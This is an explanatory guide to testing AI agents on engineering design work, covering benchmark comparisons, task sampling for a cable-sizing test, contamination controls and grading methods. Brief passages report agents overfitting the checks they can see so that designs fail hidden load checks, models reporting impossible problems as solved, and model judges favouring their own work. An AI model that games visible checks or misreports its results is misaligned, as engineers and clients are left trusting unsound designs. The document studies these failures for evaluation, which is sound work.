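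IC-Atlas, Wong's benchmark, is roughly the chip equivalent of PLE, which covers buildings and infrastructure. The agent chooses both the circuit's structure and its layout. Independent programs test whether the chip works as intended and obeys the physical rules. They also check a digital chip's timing and power after layout, and simulate an analog chip with the unwanted electrical effects of its wiring included.

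The success rates in the previous section, 25.0% for digital designs and 35.2% for analog ones, combine results from six agents. The best agent did at least as well as the average and may have done far better, so judging a claim about one agent requires that agent's own figure.

The table compares the main benchmarks. PhysDesignBench is in the last group because its agents start from a specification or a published paper and produce a finished design.

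| Benchmark | Field | Task type | Tasks | Grader | Latest top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERI, by Naser and colleagues | Nine fields of engineering | Textbook questions | 57,750 | Model judges | Above 4.30 out of 5 (2026) |
| EngiBench, as described in *PLE* | General engineering | Textbook questions | 1,760 | Programs and rubrics | Above 80% on its second level (October 2026) |
| EEBench | Electronic circuits | One stage: circuit design | 13 | Simulation and parts cost | 69.3% (September 2026) |
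| MecEng, by Gerstmayr and colleagues | Machine dynamics | One tool: simulation code | 84 | Program that compares with an expert's model | 91.4%, rigid bodies only (2026) |
| *PLE* | Electrical, civil, structural, mechanical | Whole deliverable from a project folder | 85 | Rubrics and programs | 50.6% mean score (October 2026) |
| PhysDesignBench, by Momeni and colleagues | Photonics | Whole design | 26 | Rule checks and simulation | 19.2% passed, 0.474 mean score (November 2026) |
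| IC-Atlas, by Wong | Chips | Whole design, specification to layout | 33 | Independent programs | No single top score; 25.0% of digital and 35.2% of analog designs qualified across six agents (November 2026) |

The last column is not a ranking of difficulty, because it mixes average marks, partial credit and pass rates.

### Why models look reliable on ERI and weak on PLE

A reader could conclude that language models are nearly ready for engineering work from the ERI results alone, or far from ready from the PLE results alone. Differences between the models don't explain this gap, because the leaders on PLE are about a year newer and considerably stronger than the 2025 models that scored high on ERI. The PLE models closest in age to the ERI models are open-weight models such as Kimi K2 Thinking and Llama 4 Maverick, which all scored below 7%.

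Much of the gap probably comes from the inputs. An ERI question is a single instruction that calls for a single reply, while in PLE the agent first has to find and reconcile the facts in dozens of files. An engineer who asks a model a well-posed question has already done that work.

Longer tasks also give a model more chances to make a mistake that spoils the result. Suppose a deliverable depends on 20 decisions and the model gets each one right 97% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets all 20 right only 0.97²⁰ ≈ 54% of the time. On a question-and-answer test with the same decisions as separate items, it would score about 97%.

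For example, in PLE's results on the 41 tasks that AI agents helped to build, the items in Opus 5.5's deliverables met 91% of their requirements on average, but only 41.3% of the items met every hard constraint. A judge who gave marks for each correct feature would rate this work highly, even though an engineer would have to send most of it back.

PLE's scores are low partly by design. The agents that built its tasks kept redesigning them until another agent, running on Claude Opus 5, scored below a set level. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* likewise dropped tasks that trial agents solved easily. Selecting for difficulty keeps a benchmark useful for longer, but it makes the tasks harder than an ordinary week's work, so 50.6% does not measure the share of everyday engineering that a model can do.

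But the engineers' own 44 tasks did not go through that process, and their scoring gives partial credit and omits the strict rule on hard constraints. Opus 5.5 averaged 53.1% on them, about five points more than on the other 41. Deliberate difficulty and strict marking therefore seem to explain a small part of the gap, while most of it comes from the difference between answering a question and completing a job.

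ERI is the better evidence for a claim that a model can explain a concept, check an engineer's understanding or do a calculation when someone supplies the facts, while PLE is better for a claim that an agent can take over a project folder and return finished documents. A poor score on PLE doesn't refute the first, smaller claim, because a model that fails to handle the whole folder alone may still give excellent answers to an engineer who picks out the right drawing and asks about one cable at a time.

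### Deciding whether a benchmark is close enough

A tester can fill in the nine-part form again for the benchmark and compare the two forms line by line. They rarely match exactly. For each difference, the tester should ask whether the benchmark makes the job easier or harder than the claim does, because that determines what the benchmark's results can show about the claim.

If the benchmark is easier than the claimed work, a low score is evidence against the claim, but a high score is little evidence for it. A high score on a harder benchmark does support the claim, though a low score there is little evidence against it. ERI is easier than the work described in almost any claim about producing designs, so high scores on tests like it only weakly support such claims. *AnalogLayoutWorld* notes that passing its checks does not establish that a chip factory would accept the layout. A vendor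 that promises layouts ready for manufacture therefore could not rely on a good score there, though a bad one would be a serious problem.

Suppose a British firm is considering an agent to prepare cable schedules for offices. The vendor says the agent works from the firm's own project folders and that an engineer reviews the results. PLE matches this claim well on inputs, deliverable and tools. It is stricter on human help, since its agents get none. It may not match on codes. *PLE* lists federal criteria among its sources, and its published examples price work in dollars, so a good result might not carry over to the British wiring standard. Its electrical tasks also cover much more than cables, so Opus 5.5's result on cable schedules could be very different from the 50.7% it averaged on all 27 electrical tasks.

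The firm could reasonably use PLE to choose two or three models for a trial, because a shortlist needs only a ranking of the models, and a looser match is enough for that. It could not use PLE to predict how many schedules would pass review, which would require cases like its own, with the same codes and acceptance test.

Even a small difference between tasks can matter. The photonics tasks in the tests by Momeni and colleagues include a device that separates light into four channels and an eight-channel version. GPT-6.1 Sol did substantially better than Claude Opus 5.5 on the four-channel device, but Opus 5.5 did better on the eight-channel one. Each result comes from a single run, so luck may have played a part. Still, a vendor that demonstrated only the four-channel device would have given its customers the wrong idea about the eight-channel one.

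The tester should also check that the benchmark's results include the model in the claim. PLE has a score for Claude Fable 5 (34.9%) but not for Fable 5.2, the model behind Anthropic's three working prototypes. Fable improved so much between those versions on Anthropic's own layout test that the old score is a poor guide to the new model. Google plans to release 29 of PLE's 85 tasks with their graders, which would let a tester run a model that has no score on about a third of the benchmark.

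### Broad claims need more than one benchmark

Some announcements contain several claims, and the closest benchmark may be different for each. *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, describes how the company's models improved circuits in its own AI chip, Jalapeño, and existing processor cores that use the open RISC-V design. It also covers designing a RISC-V core from a specification.

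Improving a circuit and designing one from nothing differ on nearly every line of the form. When a model improves a circuit, it starts from a working design, and the new version passes if it is smaller, faster or uses less power while doing the same job. If the model finds no improvement, the engineers can keep the old circuit. Some of the repair tasks by Liu and colleagues are fairly close to this, since they ask an agent to bring an existing chip within its targets. When a model designs a circuit from nothing, the engineers have no old one to keep. IC-Atlas is closer to this case, but a tester would still have to check whether any of its digital tasks is as large as a processor core.

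The claim about circuit boards also splits into two parts, schematic and layout. For the schematic, a tester could start with EEBench or with the board-design tasks by Qiu and colleagues. The Qiu results date from March 2026, so someone should run current models on those tasks before relying on them. For the layout, PCB-Bench and EDA Bench are closer matches. PLE's electrical tasks, despite their label, are almost no help in judging a circuit board, because the published examples concern power in buildings.

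None of these, nor Anthropic's own PCB Gym, covers the whole path from a short request to a working device, which Anthropic claims for its prototypes. To test the full claim, someone would have to write new tasks and build the boards.

### Fields with few or no tests

ERI covers chemical, environmental, materials, aerospace, fire and industrial engineering, but no benchmark in the table tests a whole deliverable in any of these fields. A company that says its model can design a distillation column or a building's evacuation plan could cite ERI as evidence of background knowledge, but would need a different test for the design itself. ERI's nine fields do not include marine, nuclear, mining or biomedical engineering.

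A field's benchmark can also have few or no tasks on the part of the field a claim concerns. PLE has only ten structural tasks. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* has at least nine tasks in each of five circuit families but only three for interfaces and drivers, so a vendor of driver chips would learn little from its overall score. The Exudyn tasks test how a machine moves, so a claim about choosing its bearings or keeping its manufacturing costs low would need a different test.

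Testers should be careful before concluding that a field has no benchmark. *PLE* states that building services and structures had no agentic benchmark, but *Buildrix* had introduced one in June 2026. The Google researchers may have finished their survey before it came out, or may not have counted it. Researchers who have just built a benchmark also have some reason to find the existing ones lacking. *PLE* describes a competing benchmark, Frontier-Eng, as close to saturation because the best agent beats its baseline on 97.9% of tasks. Beating a baseline can be much easier than producing a good design, so Frontier-Eng may be further from saturation than that figure suggests.

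Searching by deliverable and software will often find more than searching by the name of the field. For example, someone searching for "machine design" could miss MecEng, because the paper's title mentions only mechanics and spatial geometry. The comparison tables in recent benchmark papers are another quick way to find candidates, provided the tester then reads a few tasks from each one. Ten minutes of reading will usually show whether the tasks resemble the claimed work, which is hard to tell from a title or a score.

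## Choosing test tasks when no benchmark fits

When no existing benchmark is close enough to the claim, the tester has to build a small test. The British firm from the previous section, for example, wants to know how many of an agent's cable schedules for offices would pass an engineer's review. The firm only has to test this one claim, so a few dozen tasks may be enough, provided they resemble its real work.

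### Listing the kinds of job

The completed claim form gives the range of cases, here low-voltage circuits in offices. The firm can go through a year of its own cable-sizing jobs and sort them by what makes each one difficult. Five kinds might cover most of the work:

- ordinary circuits with short runs, where the current decides the cable size
- long runs, where voltage drop decides it
- circuits that need several correction factors, such as bunched cables in a warm plant room
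- supplies to distribution boards and large equipment
- jobs in which the project documents disagree or are out of date

A job that fits two kinds goes under the later one, so that the firm counts it only once.

Suppose these kinds make up 55%, 15%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the firm's jobs. A random draw of 40 jobs would contain about 22 ordinary circuits and only two jobs with conflicting documents. A model could fail both and still score 95%. The firm can avoid this by drawing eight jobs at random from each kind. Statisticians call the kinds strata and the method stratified sampling.

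Equal numbers make the test harder than the firm's normal workload, so the tester has to weight the results:

expected pass rate = sum over all kinds of (share of the firm's jobs × pass rate on that kind)

Suppose a model passes 8, 6, 4, 5 and 2 of the eight tasks in the five kinds. Its unweighted pass rate is 25 out of 40, or 62.5%, but its weighted rate is about 81%. The firm needs the weighted rate to estimate how many schedules it could use. The separate rates for each kind may be more helpful in daily work, since the firm can use them to decide which schedules an engineer has to check line by line. However, each separate rate is rough because it is based on only eight tasks.

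### Common weaknesses in published benchmarks

Few benchmark makers sample tasks as carefully as Bean and colleagues sampled papers for their review of language-model benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini then screened out papers that did not fit the review's criteria. Twenty-nine experts read the remaining 522 and kept 445. For each one, an expert answered a fixed set of questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, where its tasks came from, how it scored answers and what its makers concluded.

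| Weakness | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No definition of the ability under test | 21.8% |
| A definition that experts dispute | 47.8% of those with a definition |
| Tasks chosen at least partly because they were easy to get | 39.3% |
| Some or all tasks reused from earlier benchmarks | 42.6% |
| No uncertainty estimate or statistical test | 84.0% |
| No evidence that the benchmark measures what it should | 46.6% |

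These percentages are approximate. Two experts independently coded the same 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The review also stops at 2024 and omits specialist engineering journals, so the newest engineering benchmarks may be better or worse.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations: define the ability, measure only that ability, choose representative tasks, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics, analyse the errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. A completed claim form already contains much of the definition. For a small engineering test, choosing representative tasks and preparing for contamination probably matter most, because a tester can't correct mistakes in either after the models have run.

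A convenient source of tasks can mislead, and the review gives the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its numbers are chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's results on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers. Textbook cable problems have a similar bias. Every correction factor in Coles's shower example was 1, and a test made of such problems would be weak evidence of how a model handles bunched cables in a warm plant room. Bean and colleagues also point out that a small, well-sampled set can be more valid than a large one, which is encouraging for a firm that can produce only 40 tasks.

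### Finished company projects

A firm's own finished projects are the closest match to the work the claim describes, and an engineer has already checked the answers. The projects also contain details that nobody would think to include in a made-up task.

The folder from a finished project usually contains the answer, in the final cable schedule or in an e-mail that quotes it, so the tester has to restore the folder to its state on the day the engineer started. The tester also has to add anything the engineer knew that was never in the folder, such as a larger water heater the client mentioned by phone. Finished projects also provide few examples of the conflicts between drawings that make the work hard, because someone has usually corrected the drawings by the end.

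Confidentiality can also make it harder to test models on real engineering systems. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Real-World Engineering Tasks* (Heesch, Eilermann and colleagues, 2025) used more than 80 questions about two production systems, a real glass-foaming plant and a simulated seven-stage factory. Some required the model to explain the chain of events behind a fault, and others to predict what would happen if someone replaced part of the system. Another 20 questions covered product design, including whether a model would object to an absurd choice such as an overpowered motor. Because details of the plant were confidential, the researchers ran three of the four models on their own computers and included one cloud model for comparison.

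The models in that study are long out of date, but its method is still useful. Heesch and colleagues asked each question several times and counted only the worst answer, which suits work where one bad answer can cause damage. However, some parts of their test had too few questions. One part had only four questions for each of five abilities, so a single answer could change an ability's score by 0.25. The questions are also public now, so a newer model may have been trained on them.

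### Tasks written by engineers

When the records contain too few jobs of some kind, the tester can pay engineers to write more. Google did this through the data company Mercor for the 44 engineer-written tasks in *PLE*. The engineers wrote each request as a colleague or client would, then built the project folder around it and listed what a correct answer must contain.

When engineers write test project folders from scratch, they can choose which mistakes to test for. For example, they can put an old revision of a document next to the current one to see whether the model uses the wrong one. The folders also contain no confidential client information. But they include only the difficulties their writers thought of, so a model may do better on them than on a real project.

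The main drawback is cost. Google paid engineers an average of $4,663 for each of these tasks. Reusing folders can save money, and the 44 tasks share only 12 folders. But tasks that share a folder are not fully independent, since a model that misreads one drawing may fail several of them.

### Tasks built by agents and checked by engineers

For PLE's other 41 tasks, an engineer first filled in a form giving the situation, inputs, goal, constraints, method of verification and expected output. The form shares much with the claim form in the previous section, so a tester who has completed one can reuse most of it for the other. An agent running on Claude Opus 5 then collected public documents whose licences allowed reuse, such as federal criteria, drawing sets and manufacturers' data. It built the folder and wrote a grading program with a reference answer. The answer was independently audited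 before the engineers did their checks.

Engineers received an average of $3,157 for each task they checked and strengthened, which is $1,506, or about a third, less than for a task they wrote themselves. The true saving is smaller, because the $3,157 excludes the cost of the original brief and of running the agents. Agents evidently still leave engineers with most of the work. They help with coverage, since all ten of PLE's structural tasks were made this way, and with volume, since each of the 41 tasks has its own folder.

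An engineer still has to check every task, even if a language model has already found the obvious faults. In *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025), three language models reviewed 150 engineering problem templates, and 147 passed. In the first round of expert review, a majority of the engineers rejected 15 of those 147.

### Generated variants of a template

Gull and colleagues built templates that generate many tasks with much less work. An expert writes each template as a short program for one kind of problem, such as finding the volume of a chemical reactor. The program picks realistic values, rejects physically impossible combinations, works out the answer with every intermediate step, and writes the question. New values can also change the solution method, for example by making a smooth flow turbulent, so the variants differ in more than their arithmetic.

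An error in a template recurs in every problem it produces, so Gull and colleagues ran each of theirs 500 times to look for inconsistent arithmetic. Three experts in each of the five branches of engineering then reviewed that branch's templates, with four deliberately faulty ones mixed in. Every expert rejected all the faulty ones. It took six rounds of review for all three experts in each branch to approve every genuine template.

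To see how often a model fails on problems it can sometimes solve, evaluators need to test several variants of each one. Gull and colleagues gave 11 models 15 variants of each problem template. The small open model gpt-oss-20b averaged 0.81 out of 1 on final answers but solved all 15 variants for only 31% of the templates. The leading model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, averaged 0.99 and solved all 15 variants for 90% of the templates.

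A program must be able to compute the answers, which limits these problems to ones that resemble exam questions. A template can vary the length of a cable, but it can't easily produce a folder in which the architect's drawing contradicts the equipment list. Fifteen variants of one template also provide much less evidence about a field than fifteen separate problems.

### Keeping the answers out of the training data

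The simplest protection against contamination is to keep the tasks private, but testers who run them on a commercial model send them to the company that makes it. Testers should therefore use a service whose terms prohibit the company from training on their data. Otherwise, they should assume that later models may have been trained on the tasks.

Keeping a task private does not help if its source material is public. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) gives the example of a private medical benchmark built from published case reports, which could have been in a model's training data. A private cable task adapted from a published worked example has the same weakness. PLE's agent-built tasks also rely on public documents, but the agent under test has to calculate or optimise to reach an answer that no document contains. This reduces the problem considerably, though a model trained on the documents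 may still find the relevant information in them faster.

Changing the numbers in a task is another control. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that scores fall sharply on MaxxBench, a test that makes small changes to the requirements or starting code of familiar programming tasks. The effect in engineering may depend on the model. For *EngiBench*, the set of textbook-style problems from the previous section, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewrote each problem with new numbers and a new context. On multi-step problems, accuracy fell by 8.3% to 11.4% for three small models but by only 1.2% for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash. These falls don't prove that the small models had memorised the originals, since unfamiliar wording can also confuse a weak model.

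Changing the dimensions in a task controls for memorisation only if it changes the right answer. The flat 6 mm² cable in the shower example loses about 7.3 millivolts per amp per metre. At 26 A, it reaches the usual voltage-drop limit of 5% (11.5 V on a 230 V supply) at about 60 m. If the tester lengthens the run from 20 m to 40 m, the right answer is still 6 mm², so a model can pass by repeating a memorised answer. That answer fails if the run becomes 70 m, which requires 10 mm² cable. The tester should also move the 70 m task to the group of long runs, because voltage drop now determines the cable size.

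Finally, the tester can use projects that are newer than the model's training data. *Harness or Model?* (2026), a study of coding agents, listed every model's training cutoff before the first scored run. The latest was 31 January 2026, so the study added a 30-day margin and set 2 March as the earliest acceptable date. A model with a similar name had a March cutoff, and a provider could have undone the control by quietly substituting it. The private tasks also contained canary strings, unique markers that would reveal a leak if a model reproduced them, but the study did not check whether the models could do so. It acknowledges that a list of cutoffs can't rule out exposure by undocumented routes.

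Dates need more care in engineering than in programming. The relevant date is when each document first became public, which can be years before the project ended. For example, the drawings for an office completed in October 2026 may have been on a council's planning website since 2024.

Even a good set of recent tasks stays useful only briefly after it is published. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used programming benchmark built from finished changes to real software. Eighteen months after releasing it, OpenAI described it as increasingly contaminated in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI later reported that the best pass rate on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Models improved quickly in that period, so contamination need not explain the rise, but outsiders cannot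 easily tell how much each contributed. A firm that wants to test next year's models should plan to replace some of its tasks.

### The trouble with keeping only the tasks a model fails

Some test makers run a strong model on their candidate tasks and keep only the ones it fails. This delays saturation, but a firm that discards the tasks the model passed can no longer tell how often a model succeeds on ordinary work.

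The method can also remove whole kinds of work from a test. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, warn that it can eliminate coverage of skills that a task requires but the filtering model already has. In the cable test, it might delete nearly all the ordinary circuits, which make up 55% of the firm's jobs.

A worse problem is that a good model is often marked wrong because the task itself is faulty. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined 98 physics questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. In 86 cases the question or its official answer was faulty, and in four the grader had rejected a correct answer. The model had made a genuine mistake in only eight. A harder test made from these 98 questions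 would have consisted mostly of faulty ones.

If a firm keeps only the tasks that a model fails, the share of faulty tasks in its test set rises as the model improves. Suppose a firm has 100 candidate tasks, ten of which have a wrong reference answer, and the model solves 90% of the sound ones. It fails nine sound tasks and probably all ten faulty ones, so more than half of the tasks the firm keeps are faulty. With a model that solves 98% of the sound tasks, about five in six would be faulty.

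Filtering also distorts comparisons between models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) filtered four sets of language questions with 18 models. The rankings depended on which model did the filtering, and that model tended to be penalised most. The filtered sets also contained disproportionately many questions whose answers people disagreed about. The 18 models are tiny by current standards, but a recent study found a related problem.

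Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, took multiple-choice questions from a Ukrainian exam for judges and removed those that Claude Haiku 4.5 could often answer from the options alone. Given only the options for the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing, but GPT-5.6 scored 52%. Engineering deliverables are not multiple-choice, so the exact figures don't apply to them, but filtering against one model did not guarantee that a stronger one would also fail.

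PLE's agent-built tasks went through a milder filter of this type, because agents redesigned the tasks on which Claude Opus 5 scored too high instead of discarding them. The audit and the engineers' checks should also have removed many faulty answers. The filter may still have put Opus 5 at a disadvantage against other models. The published scores don't show whether it did, because they separate the two kinds of task only for the newer Opus 5.5.

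The firm can avoid these problems by finalising its task list before it runs any model. If it later finds a faulty task, it should remove that task whether the models passed or failed it. It should also check some of the tasks that the models passed, because if engineers look only at the failures, they will remove the faulty tasks that lowered the score and leave the ones that raised it.

### A 40-task plan for cable sizing

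The table shows a test plan for the British firm, which keeps the five kinds of job and gives each one eight tasks. For finished projects and templates, the costs assume an engineer's time at $100 an hour, ten hours to prepare a finished project, and twelve hours to write a template that yields two tasks. These figures are guesses, which the firm should correct after preparing its first few projects and templates. The other costs are PLE's average payments.

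| Kind of job | Share of the firm's jobs | Sources of the eight tasks | Expert cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary circuits | 55% | 8 finished projects | $8,000 |
| Long runs | 15% | 4 finished projects, 4 variants from 2 templates | $6,400 |
| Several correction factors | 15% | 8 variants from 4 templates | $4,800 |
| Supplies to boards and large equipment | 10% | 4 finished projects, 4 agent-built tasks | $16,628 |
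| Conflicting or outdated documents | 5% | 8 tasks written by engineers | $37,304 |
| **Total** | **100%** | **40 tasks** | **$73,132** |

The ordinary circuits all come from finished projects, because the firm has plenty of these and they match the claim best. The firm should pick the circuits at random from projects whose documents are newer than the models' training data. Templates work well for generating tasks that test correction factors, since a program can calculate the right cable size for any combination of temperature, grouping and insulation. To match the claim, the values for each task should appear in a small project folder rather than in a question.

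Agents could build tasks about the supplies to boards that are similar to PLE's cable-sizing task. These tasks would have to use the British wiring standard, and an engineer who knows it would have to check them. Engineers write the tasks with conflicting documents, because finished projects contain few such documents and templates can't produce them well. One or two of these tasks might have no acceptable answer until the agent being tested asks a question, and the grading would have to allow for that.

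The conflict tasks take up half the budget, although conflicts account for only 5% of the jobs. This is reasonable if a missed conflict could put an undersized cable into a building. A firm with less money could write four of these tasks instead of eight and save $18,652, but it would learn very little about this kind of job from four. It might do better to set all eight in two shared folders. PLE's average is probably too high for these tasks anyway, since many of PLE's tasks involve more than sizing cables.

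If engineers wrote all 40 tasks at PLE's average rate, the test would cost $186,520, about two and a half times the $73,132 total. Neither total includes the fees for running the models or the time to grade their schedules. The lower total also leaves out the briefs and computing for the four agent-built tasks.

A second engineer should also size the cables in every task without seeing the reference answer, which would cost another $8,000 at two hours a task. When the experts in the study by Gull and colleagues did this for the templates, about 9% of their comparable answers differed from the official one by more than 1%. At that rate, the firm would have three or four disagreements to settle before it ran the first model.

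## Grading an engineering deliverable

The British firm has 40 tasks with checked reference answers, and each agent it tests will return 40 cable schedules. The firm must decide which schedules are good enough. A grader can compare a number with the right answer, run the design through a simulator or rule checker, test the finished design's external behaviour, or read the design against a list of criteria. An engineer can also review the design without knowing who or what produced it. These methods miss different faults, so a good test usually combines several.

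### A number with a tolerance

The easiest method is to accept a number if it falls within a set tolerance of the reference answer. In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It as Solved*, Yang and Wang (2026) graded mechanics problems this way, with a basic tolerance of 1%. Before using a problem, they put it through several checks, which are a useful guide to what can go wrong.

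Two independent programs had to agree on every reference answer to one part in a million, because a grading tolerance can't make up for a wrong reference. Each common textbook shortcut also had to be off by more than 10% on at least one of the requested numbers. For a curved strip that snaps through under load, for example, one shortcut gives the critical force to within 0.3% but gets the bending moment at the clamp wrong by 68%. Grading only the force would pass a model that had used an unsuitable method.

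The problems also had to stay at least 5% away from any point where the conclusion changes. The 6 mm² shower cable, carrying 26 A over 60 m, is too close to such a point because it loses about 11.4 V against a limit of 11.5 V. A grader with a 2% tolerance would also accept 11.6 V, so it would give an answer the same mark whether it passes or fails the cable.

The firm would do better to grade the chosen cable size, and to penalise an undersized cable much more heavily than an oversized one. A correct size is still weak evidence of correct work, because cables come in only a few sizes and a model can read the wrong drawing yet choose the correct 6 mm² cable.

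### Simulators and rule checkers

When many designs are acceptable, the grader has to check whether a design meets the requirements instead of comparing it with a single answer. EngDesign, the benchmark by Guo and colleagues, has 101 tasks in nine areas, including controllers, structures and analog chips. The model returns its design in a fixed format, such as parameters or code, so that a script can extract it. The script then checks the design, often by simulation, and returns a pass or fail, a score out of 100 and a log. For a controller, it might check how quickly the output settles, how far it overshoots and how close the system is to instability.

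Each task has a reference design that meets every requirement, which proves that the task is possible. A third of the tasks need specialist software such as MATLAB or Cadence, so not every tester can rerun them. The score out of 100 gives partial credit, such as 20 points for a controller that is stable but performs poorly. Partial credit helps researchers measure progress, but a customer would mostly want to know whether the design passed.

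A rule checker can be too lenient. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) tested models that write code to build machine parts such as flanges and brackets. Their grader measured each finished solid directly and applied 122 checks across 13 tasks, covering properties such as dimensions, hole positions and volume. Partway through, they found that some checks were too permissive. Tightening them changed 18 of 519 verdicts from pass to fail and none from fail to pass. Lenient errors are to be expected, because a part will pass if nobody wrote a check for its fault.

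The width of the tolerances mattered much less. Making every tolerance four times wider changed no verdicts for agents that worked with measurements of their parts. Their errors were evidently large, such as a missing feature or a hole in the wrong place.

A script can't check a requirement that its writer left out. For example, a script that checks only the holes in a bracket will pass a design that has the right holes in the right places but leaves no room for a spanner.

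### Checks that the agent can see

Engineers run simulations while they design, so a realistic test should let agents do the same. But an agent may then design to satisfy the simulation instead of the requirements. *CADAgentBench* (Wu, 2026) tests for this with 200 mechanical tasks drawn from industrial parts and published standards. In some tasks the agent reconstructs a part, and in others it designs one that can carry given loads. The agent can use a physics solver as it works. A separate program then grades the part's geometry and applies load checks that the agent has not seen.

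Wu found that design agents overfitted the checks they could see and failed the final ones. For example, an agent that can test a bracket only under a vertical load may trim away the material that would resist a sideways load. The best of 11 agents still scored 75.0% overall, but a tester who relied on the visible checks would have overestimated the agents.

The firm could let the agent use ordinary cable-sizing software and then apply its own further checks. For the grading to be fair, those checks should cover only requirements that appear in the project documents. *PLE*, Google's benchmark of engineering project folders, prohibits hidden grading traps in the tasks its agents built.

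Showing an agent the grader's results raises its score. When Guo and colleagues gave the 2025 model o3 its scores and logs after each attempt, its pass rate on 71 of the tasks reached almost 60% after ten rounds. Without feedback, it had passed about a third of the full set. The content of the feedback matters too. In *AIChipBench* (2026), four coding agents designing AI accelerators (chips for running AI models) succeeded 25 to 47 percentage points more often when the feedback located the first error in the chip's stored values than when it covered only the outputs. The firm should therefore decide before the test what feedback its engineers could realistically supply.

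### Testing what the finished design does

*EDA Bench*, in which agents reconstruct circuit boards, grades each board by its behaviour at the connectors. The grader finds the connectors in the submitted KiCad project, extracts the copper tracks, applies signals to the connectors in a circuit simulator and measures the response, so a board can use a different internal design and still earn full marks. Scores are capped for boards with a severe fault, such as a short circuit or swapped pins, so that they can't make up the marks elsewhere.

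The developers also tested the grader. All 35 reference boards scored 1.0, and 35 deliberately broken versions scored at most 0.15. Another 162 altered boards, with faults such as unconnected pads or signals tied to ground, gave the expected results. Harmless changes barely affected the score, and a board with renamed parts kept full marks. Any tester can do the same on a small scale. The firm could undersize one cable in a reference schedule to see whether its grader marks it down, then submit a different but equally good schedule to see whether that passes.

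In results from May 2026, an agent running on GPT-5.5 produced a project that the grader could open and evaluate for all 35 tasks, but it scored only 2.79%. At a higher reasoning setting, it produced only 21 such projects but scored 4.58%, the best result. A grader that checked only whether the files opened would have ranked the two settings in the wrong order. These scores are too old to describe current models.

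Mechanical parts can also look right but fail mechanically. *CAD-bench*, a mechanical counterpart to *EDA Bench*, tests for this. Its 17 tasks include threaded parts that must fit together and gear trains that must work in a physical simulation.

A test that checks only a chip design's outputs can miss faults in its internal state. *AIChipBench* regraded 144 saved submissions and found 85 test sequences that failed within the required 32 steps. In 17 of those (20%), the outputs were correct and only the values stored inside the chip were wrong. An output check would have passed those 17, although a wrong stored value could affect the output later. *EDA Bench* likewise warns that its score does not establish electrical safety, reliability at high temperatures, regulatory compliance or readiness for production.

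### Rubrics and model judges

Simulators are little help in grading a memo or an explanation of why one drawing replaces another. Testers usually grade these with a rubric, a weighted list of yes-or-no criteria. A model judge is a language model that decides whether the deliverable meets each criterion.

The 44 engineer-written tasks in *PLE* have 941 criteria, about 21 per task. In the task about a corrected cost estimate, the memo earns 10 points for stating the right subtotal, $1,303,717.70, while a criterion about presentation may be worth 1. The score is points earned divided by points available. Such a rubric can miss anything its writer did not anticipate. A memo with the right subtotal and an invented reason for it could get full marks unless a criterion covers the reason.

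The judge can also affect the score. Claude Opus 5.5 judged these criteria for every model in PLE, including itself. To see how much this mattered, the Google researchers had three judges regrade 1,159 of Opus 5.5's runs.

| Judge | Same verdict as the second Opus 5.5 pass | Change in the regraded scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, second pass | 98.7% (compared with its first pass) | None |
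| Claude Opus 5 | 95.8% | 3.3 points higher |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.5% | 1.3 points higher |

Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.97 for the repeated judge and 0.90 for the other two. The ranking of the seven harnesses hardly changed. These are good results, but a disagreement of about 4% still amounts to roughly one criterion per task, which could matter a lot if that criterion is the one worth 10 points.

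The researchers also looked for self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own work. They compared the scores of Gemini 4 Argon and Opus 5.5 on the 44 tasks in one harness. When Gemini replaced Opus as judge, Gemini's score rose by 3.6 points and Opus's by 1.3. The 2.3-point difference combines both judges' preferences, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

The 44 tasks make up about half of the benchmark, so a bias of 2.3 points on them would change an overall score by about 1.2 points. That is small compared with Opus 5.5's 7.4-point lead over Gemini, but about half of its 2.3-point lead over GPT-6 Astra, which did not serve as a judge.

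The main gap in this evidence is that the researchers compared the judges only with one another, and these judges, like ERI's, may share the same mistakes. A tester should have an engineer grade a sample of the deliverables without seeing the judge's verdicts, then look most closely at where the engineer and the judge disagree on heavily weighted criteria.

### Blind review by an engineer

In a blind review, the engineer doesn't know which model produced the work or what other graders concluded. An engineer can notice faults that nobody listed and see when the task itself is unclear.

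Rodrigues and colleagues had a practising mechanical engineer review 81 machine parts without seeing the grading program's verdicts. The engineer was a co-author but had written neither the specifications nor the program. The engineer's verdicts matched the program's on 82.7% of the parts. Ten of the 14 disagreements came from one task, an L-shaped bracket whose specification could be read as asking for a base either 40 mm or 48 mm deep. Without that task, agreement rose to 93.5%. A firm that relied on the program alone would have blamed the models for following a reasonable reading of an ambiguous specification.

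The study had only one reviewer, so it cannot show how much engineers disagree. Two reviewers and a third to settle disputes would be better, but at two hours per schedule and $100 an hour, two reviews of all 40 schedules would cost the firm $16,000 for each model. Two reviews of a random sample of ten would cost $4,000. The firm could mix in some schedules by its own engineers, in the same template, to measure how often the reviewers reject work that the firm would normally accept.

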